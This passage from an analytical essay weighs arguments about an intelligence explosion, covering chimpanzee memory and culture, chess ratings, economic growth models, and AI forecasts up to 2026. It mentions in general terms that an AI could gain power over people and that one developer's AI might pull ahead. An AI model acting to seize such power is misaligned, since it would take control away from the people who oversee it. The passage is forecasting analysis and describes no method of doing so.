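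Ayumu had far more practice than the students, who had one session each. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan then put a version of the game online, and about 170 people played it. On five numerals, 66 of them came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, though the online version was easier because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1. Ayumu still did better on longer lists, reportedly managing eight numerals about 80 percent of the time, while the best online player managed seven 60 percent of the time, over only five attempts.

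Humans do better on other tests of working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees hold about two items in mind, give or take one, compared with about seven for human adults. They put chimpanzees at the level of children aged four or five. But a researcher on a 2019 experiment that needed little training compared them to seven-year-olds, as quoted in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*. Unlike humans, the chimpanzees in that experiment did not use search strategies to make the task easier, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*.

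Vinding's claim is therefore true of one exceptional chimpanzee on one kind of visual task, but probably false of working memory in general. This matters to the larger argument because working memory is a trait of individuals that limits what they can learn from others. Someone who could keep only two things in mind would struggle to follow a long recipe, however patient the teacher. Read and colleagues think that growth in working memory helped make complex technology possible, which would mean that culture depended on a change in the brain.

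### Why the tests cannot divide the credit

Apes that grow up among people hear speech and see tools every day, but they do not acquire human culture, and none has learned to write or do algebra. Distinctively human skills therefore require a biological difference. They also require culture, since Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of them. If removing either biology or culture would eliminate nearly all of these skills, no test can assign each a fixed share of human power.

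Critics of arguments like Vinding's also argue that about six million years of separate evolution gave humans a larger brain and adaptations for language, teaching, art and humour. A defender can accept this and reply that these adaptations made humans powerful only by letting culture accumulate. Even then, it is unclear how much a better learner than humans could do with the same culture.

### Do other animals improve what they inherit?

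Recent experiments have blurred Vinding's line between humans, who build on their ancestors' inventions, and all other animals.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in total, a puzzle box and everything needed to work it. After three months, none had succeeded. The researchers then taught one animal in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from a trained bee how to open a two-step box that untrained bees never managed to open. Both species can acquire skills that they do not seem to invent. But humans designed the boxes and trained the first animals, so neither experiment shows animals building up such a skill over generations.

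*Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* comes closer to testing improvement. The researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a box, and later a high-ranking female demonstrated a quicker one. Most animals kept the old method as long as it worked. When the researchers made it much less efficient, most of those who had watched a skilled chimpanzee switched. When they returned to the original task, a majority now combined techniques they had already learned. Chimpanzees can improve on an inherited method, but seem to do so mainly when the old one stops working well.

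The evidence from the wild is less direct. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that chimpanzees in different places have added local refinements to shared ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites. Nobody saw these refinements develop over the generations, so Boesch infers their history from present differences.

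Part of the dispute is over what "cumulative culture" means. Reindl and colleagues explain that some researchers call culture cumulative whenever repeated learning and invention make a practice more efficient. Japanese macaques may qualify under this definition, because their ways of washing food improved over 60 years. Other researchers require a result that no individual could have invented alone, and on the evidence available in 2020, only humans seemed to meet that standard. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture is unique in being open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of things without settling on a fixed best solution.

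The first definition weakens Vinding's claim that chimpanzees are at zero. Open-endedness gives him a better version of the claim, since a species might cross a real threshold from a culture that stalls to one that keeps developing. But it also makes his forecast harder to defend, because a culture with no built-in stopping point gives no reason to expect later gains to be small.

### The human range in chess

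The ladder of intelligence that Vinding criticises puts the village idiot thirty points above the chimpanzee and only ten below Einstein. These numbers express an intuition rather than test results. Vinding compares them with chess ratings, which measure playing strength.

An early beginner has a chess rating of about 300, a novice about 800, and an "Expert" between 2000 and 2199. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any human, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. On these figures, the human range covers 2,582 of the 3,300 points between an early beginner and a perfect player, or 78 percent. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. Vinding concludes that the human range is wide and the room above it is surprisingly small.

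These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player is *D* points behind, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 700 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7 percent. Vinding's figure of 1.5 percent is close, but he calls it a winning percentage, and the weaker player need not win at all. Three or four draws in a hundred games would be enough.

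The formula measures how reliably one player beats another, not how much better that player understands the game. Suppose one player is rated 100 points higher and scores 64 percent against the other. If the two played only best-of-nine matches, with no drawn games, the stronger player would win about 81 percent of the matches, which corresponds to a gap of about 250 points. The gap widens because a longer contest leaves less room for luck, even though neither player has improved. A gap of 700 points at the top of chess therefore need not represent the same difference in ability as 700 points lower down, and neither can be compared with a gap in scientific talent.

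Draws also compress the top of the rating scale. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a strong player who makes no serious mistake can take half a point from a perfect one. Someone who drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest would score 5 percent and could be rated only about 510 points lower, even if they understood almost none of the perfect player's reasoning. Many contests outside chess give the weaker side no equivalent of a draw.

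Humans and computers also don't share a single rating scale. A rating has meaning only within a group of players who play each other, and chess programs, called engines, now earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, often from uneven opening positions that make draws less likely. The leaders on some engine lists have been rated above 3600 for years. Because 3600 on such a list is not equivalent to 3600 among humans, these ratings don't prove that engines have passed Vinding's ceiling, but they make the ceiling of little use for measuring the distance above Carlsen.

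Handicap games give a better sense of that distance. Engines win nearly every even game, so the human score can hardly fall further, but games in which the engine starts a piece down can still show how much stronger it is. Grandmasters have lost fast games to the engine Leela Chess Zero even when it began without a knight, an advantage that should normally decide a game between two strong humans. Fast games favour machines, so these results are weaker evidence about slow chess, but the gap still looks much larger than Vinding's comparison suggests.

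The four decades are better evidence, since they do not depend on how the rating scale is built. They show that going from novice to champion took a great deal of engineering. But engines have kept improving for almost three decades since Kasparov's defeat, so by the same measure the range of skill above the best human is also wide. A single system can cover the range much faster. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and within a day it was stronger than the leading engine of the time. It needed the hardware and research of earlier decades, but none of the chess knowledge that humans had accumulated over centuries.

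Chess ratings also measure current skill, whereas the ladder is supposed to rank minds by what they are capable of. Carlsen was once a beginner, so one person with one brain can gain most of those 2,582 points in a lifetime. A fair test of the ladder would compare people who had all had equally good training. Vinding's figures show how much training and inherited knowledge can add, which supports his view of culture, but they do not show that human brains differ widely.

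### Whether any ladder would do

Vinding admits that chess is only one limited game. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further and reject any single scale for all minds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. A brilliant chess program cannot find its way to city hall, for example, while a self-driving car can do that but cannot play chess. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

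Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts against the ladder and also against drawing broad conclusions from chess, since a system that excels at one task may not excel at others. Likewise, a system that makes an error no human would make may still be highly capable at other tasks. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising weaknesses, rather than pass through a stage at which it resembles a human in everything.

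The worry that AI could gain power over people does not depend on a universal scale of intelligence. The chimpanzee Ayumu could beat untrained students at remembering numerals, and chimpanzees beat toddlers at using a stick, but humans still decide what happens to chimpanzees. An AI would not need to be better than people at everything, only at the particular things that determine who has power. Neither chess ratings nor tests with cups and stickers measure those things.

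## What economic growth and AI progress show

Vinding's essay appeals to what economists know about growth but gives few details. He gave them in a 2022 post that contrasts two simple models of progress. In Model 1, the cognitive ability of individual minds is by far the main limit on progress, so once AI exceeds people at enough mental tasks, the economy begins to double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside hardware, energy and the tools that make other tools. Machines overtake people at one task after another over many decades, and growth continues much as before.

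How much faster thinking would speed up progress depends on how much of the time behind each advance goes to thinking. If thinking takes up half the time, and building, testing and waiting take up the rest, machines that thought infinitely fast would only double the pace. If thinking takes up 90 percent, they would make progress ten times as fast. For the world economy to double in one year instead of 23, thinking would have to take up about 96 percent of the time. These figures assume that AI cannot also speed up building and testing, an assumption Vinding's critics dispute.

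Explosive growth could happen without a local takeoff. Hanson expects AI to bring explosive growth through a whole economy of competing systems, with no single system far ahead. Evidence for explosive growth therefore does not show that one project would produce it alone, though evidence against any explosion also counts against a local takeoff.

### Sixty years of slowing growth

World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Over that period, computers far surpassed people at calculation and memory, and engineers came to rely on them in nearly every field. Vinding argues that if human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen.

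Vinding also thinks the slowdown in economic growth breaks a very old pattern of accelerating growth. The world economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution then brought faster growth than ever. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, but it now grows more slowly than it did then. Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence and relies on them taken together.

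His other evidence concerns physical limits, and it partly fills the gap in the zero-to-one argument. Electric motors, pumps and power lines often run at about 90 percent efficiency, and signals already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light. The economist Robert Gordon argues that many of the great innovations between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once. But one commenter on the post called the efficiency figures "seriously cherry picked." When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but present ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1 percent of sunlight into food. Another commenter pointed out that progress usually comes from new technologies, so limits on old ones are weak evidence about growth as a whole.

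One rival explanation for the slowdown is falling birth rates. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because money can buy more AIs to do research much more directly than it can produce more human researchers. Vinding replies that innovations per person have fallen too, so population explains only part of the slowdown. One of his graphs supporting this uses Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science, which may undercount recent discoveries whose importance nobody had yet recognised. The commenter who raised that problem still accepted falling growth as significant evidence for Vinding's view.

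### Workers that can be copied

The same commenter then asked why Model 2 should rule out explosive growth, even if there are many bottlenecks and machines overtake people gradually. A new human worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, but if robots could do the same work, factories could build them in days. The robots could then build more mines, chip factories and power stations, so the amount of hardware could soar even if individual chips stopped improving.

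Vinding answered that machines have been replacing people at important tasks for a long time, and growth has fallen anyway. He saw no reason to expect the next tasks to be different. Industrial robots were increasing in number by about 12 percent a year, and even if they one day made up most of the workforce, growth at that rate would be far from an explosion. He agreed that there would eventually be far more robots than today.

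The commenter compared this with forecasting the spread of fusion power from the number of fusion plants today. Once fusion became the cheapest source of energy, the old growth rate would be useless as a guide. This comparison seems right, and it makes the 12 percent figure a weak reply. But the commenter had no figure for hardware either. Both sides need to know how long an automated economy, including its mines and power stations, would take to build a copy of itself. If it takes six years, output grows by about 12 percent a year, but if it takes less than one year, output more than doubles annually, even without further invention.

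| Growth in world output per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3.2 percent (forecast for 2026) | 22 years |
| 5.5 percent (roughly the 1950s and 1960s) | 13 years |
| 12 percent (industrial robots, in Vinding's example) | 6 years |
| 19 percent (Christiano's four-year doubling) | 4 years |
| 30 percent (a common threshold for "explosive" growth) | 2.6 years |
| 100 percent | 1 year |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months |

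Vinding thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. Naam cites Intel as an example of a self-improving loop that never exploded, and adds that Intel's and Google's percentage growth slowed as the companies became larger.

AI companies have so far been an exception. According to *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 percent, and in 2026 Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter. Four such quarters would multiply it by 81, a pace no company could keep up for long. Revenue growth also measures how fast sales increase, which is different from how fast a company improves its own products. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a company with billions in revenue must grow slowly.

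Intel's history also covers only partial automation. Its computers became thousands of times faster, but human engineers remained part of every design cycle, and a cycle can go only as fast as its slow parts allow. A cycle without human engineers might still run into limits on factories and energy, but Intel's record cannot show how soon.

### Growth since the forecasts

Vinding gave a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would make the economy double in under a year. He set no deadline, so a few years of ordinary growth do little to confirm this forecast. In a 2023 appendix, he made a forecast that is easier to check, giving a less than 10 percent chance that US or world output would more than double by 2027. Even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, world output would now have to grow by roughly 80 percent in one year for that to happen.

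The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecast world growth of 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). These figures are slightly above Vinding's 3 percent for the 2010s, but they do not show a recovery, because IMF and OECD figures are usually higher than those in the World Bank series he used. The IMF and OECD give more weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

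In 2026, the war in the Middle East also tested how an energy bottleneck affects growth. Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimated that the strait's closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if suppliers had not adapted. Rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere, stored fuel and an economy that needs less oil than it once did reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. People found ways around much of the bottleneck, but stored fuel runs out, and replacing lost energy is easier than doubling the supply.

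US productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, has not taken off either. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That rate compounds one quarter's gain of about 0.9 percent over a year, so it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is close to the 2.2 percent average the Bureau had reported earlier in 2026 for the current business cycle.

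Companies' spending on AI has lifted economic growth. Xinhua reported that the OECD credited the global boom in AI investment, and the production and trade that supply it, with supporting the world economy in 2026. This spending raises output even if the finished systems have not yet made anyone more productive.

Vinding can fairly count the growth figures as a success for Model 2. AI systems improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, while world economic growth hardly changed. But slow adoption would produce the same figures. The OECD found that fewer than one person in ten uses AI every day, and that most firms with AI have not yet reorganised their work around it. It estimates that wider and more intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Even if world growth rose by the full 0.6 points, output would still take nearly 19 years to double. However,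 the OECD based its estimate on current levels of adoption, so it is of little use for predicting growth in an economy where AI could do nearly every job.

### AI capability since 2023

In the same 2023 appendix, Vinding predicted that the relative growth of large AI models' capabilities would probably slow within a few years, for three reasons. If spending on the largest models kept growing as it had since 2012, a single model would cost more than the output of the United States by about 2026. The computation models used was growing by a factor of hundreds every two years, while hardware memory and bandwidth at most doubled. And developers were likely to run out of high-quality text before 2026. Vinding acknowledged that engineers might get around the memory problem, or that AI might generate good training data itself.

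Vinding was right that spending could not keep growing as it had, since no model has cost anything close to US economic output. But AI capabilities kept rising. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can now often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks if the results are easy to check. Its author forecast that by the end of 2026 they would succeed about half the time on fairly difficult tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades, excluding tasks that need many new ideas. The author had come to expect much faster progress in some areas, whereas Vinding had expected a slowdown.

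Success at such tasks doesn't show which of the two models is right, because Model 2 also allows very fast progress where thinking makes up nearly all of the work. Writing a program is work of this kind, since it needs no factory and the program can be tested quickly. AI research is a harder case, because researchers have a limited number of computers on which to test new ideas for training a model.

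AI has made less progress on work with less clearly defined goals. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* finds the evidence for faster progress less decisive than it looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. It describes several attempts to measure this weakness, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the largest open questions in forecasting. A persistent gap would support Model 2, since messy work makes up so much of the economy. But pass/fail tests can hide progress, because a model that improves from hopeless to nearly good enough still fails.

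### How close the leaders are

This evidence does not yet show whether one project could leave the rest behind. According to *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than OpenAI's in 2025, which observers could explain at the time as a smaller competitor catching up. The best publicly downloadable models trail the leading companies' models by some months. This looks like the competitive field that Hanson described, in which ideas leak and rivals catch up, although revenue is only a rough guide to who has the better models.

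Public models may also be a poor guide to what companies have. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report gives no reason to think either company is far ahead of the other. But if companies stop releasing their best systems, outsiders can no longer learn from using them, and public rankings would not show a widening lead.

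A lag of a few months also represents more progress when research is faster. If research went ten times as fast everywhere and a rival stayed six months behind the leader, the gap would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Rivals with their own AI researchers might catch up faster, but they would have to do so about ten times as fast just to keep the gap from growing. Close competition today is therefore only weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

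### What forecasters expect

Many forecasters now expect such a period soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The post from Redwood Research is more cautious. Its author gives a slightly less than 30 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15 percent, and admits these guesses are unstable.

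The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He had earlier appeared with Tamay Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, so even a prominent sceptic of short timelines seems to have moved closer to the others.

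Faster research would not necessarily lead to rapid economic growth or leave one developer dominant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They expect society to face many hard decisions in quick succession, such as those about new weapons or the moral standing of digital minds. This could happen even with several leading developers.

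Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the wider dispute over whether AI will transform society comes from different beliefs about the history and future of technological change, more than from facts about the technology itself. Vinding's two models fit this explanation well. Someone who credits past growth to clever individuals will see AI's success at programming as the start of an explosion, while someone who credits it to whole economies will wait for evidence of one in the growth figures.

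In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. They claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. But good ideas tend to become harder to find, and a process with several steps may be no faster than its slowest one. For an explosion to happen, each improvement must make the next one easier by enough to outweigh both effects, many times in a row. Thorstad finds that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, fail to show that improvements would do this.
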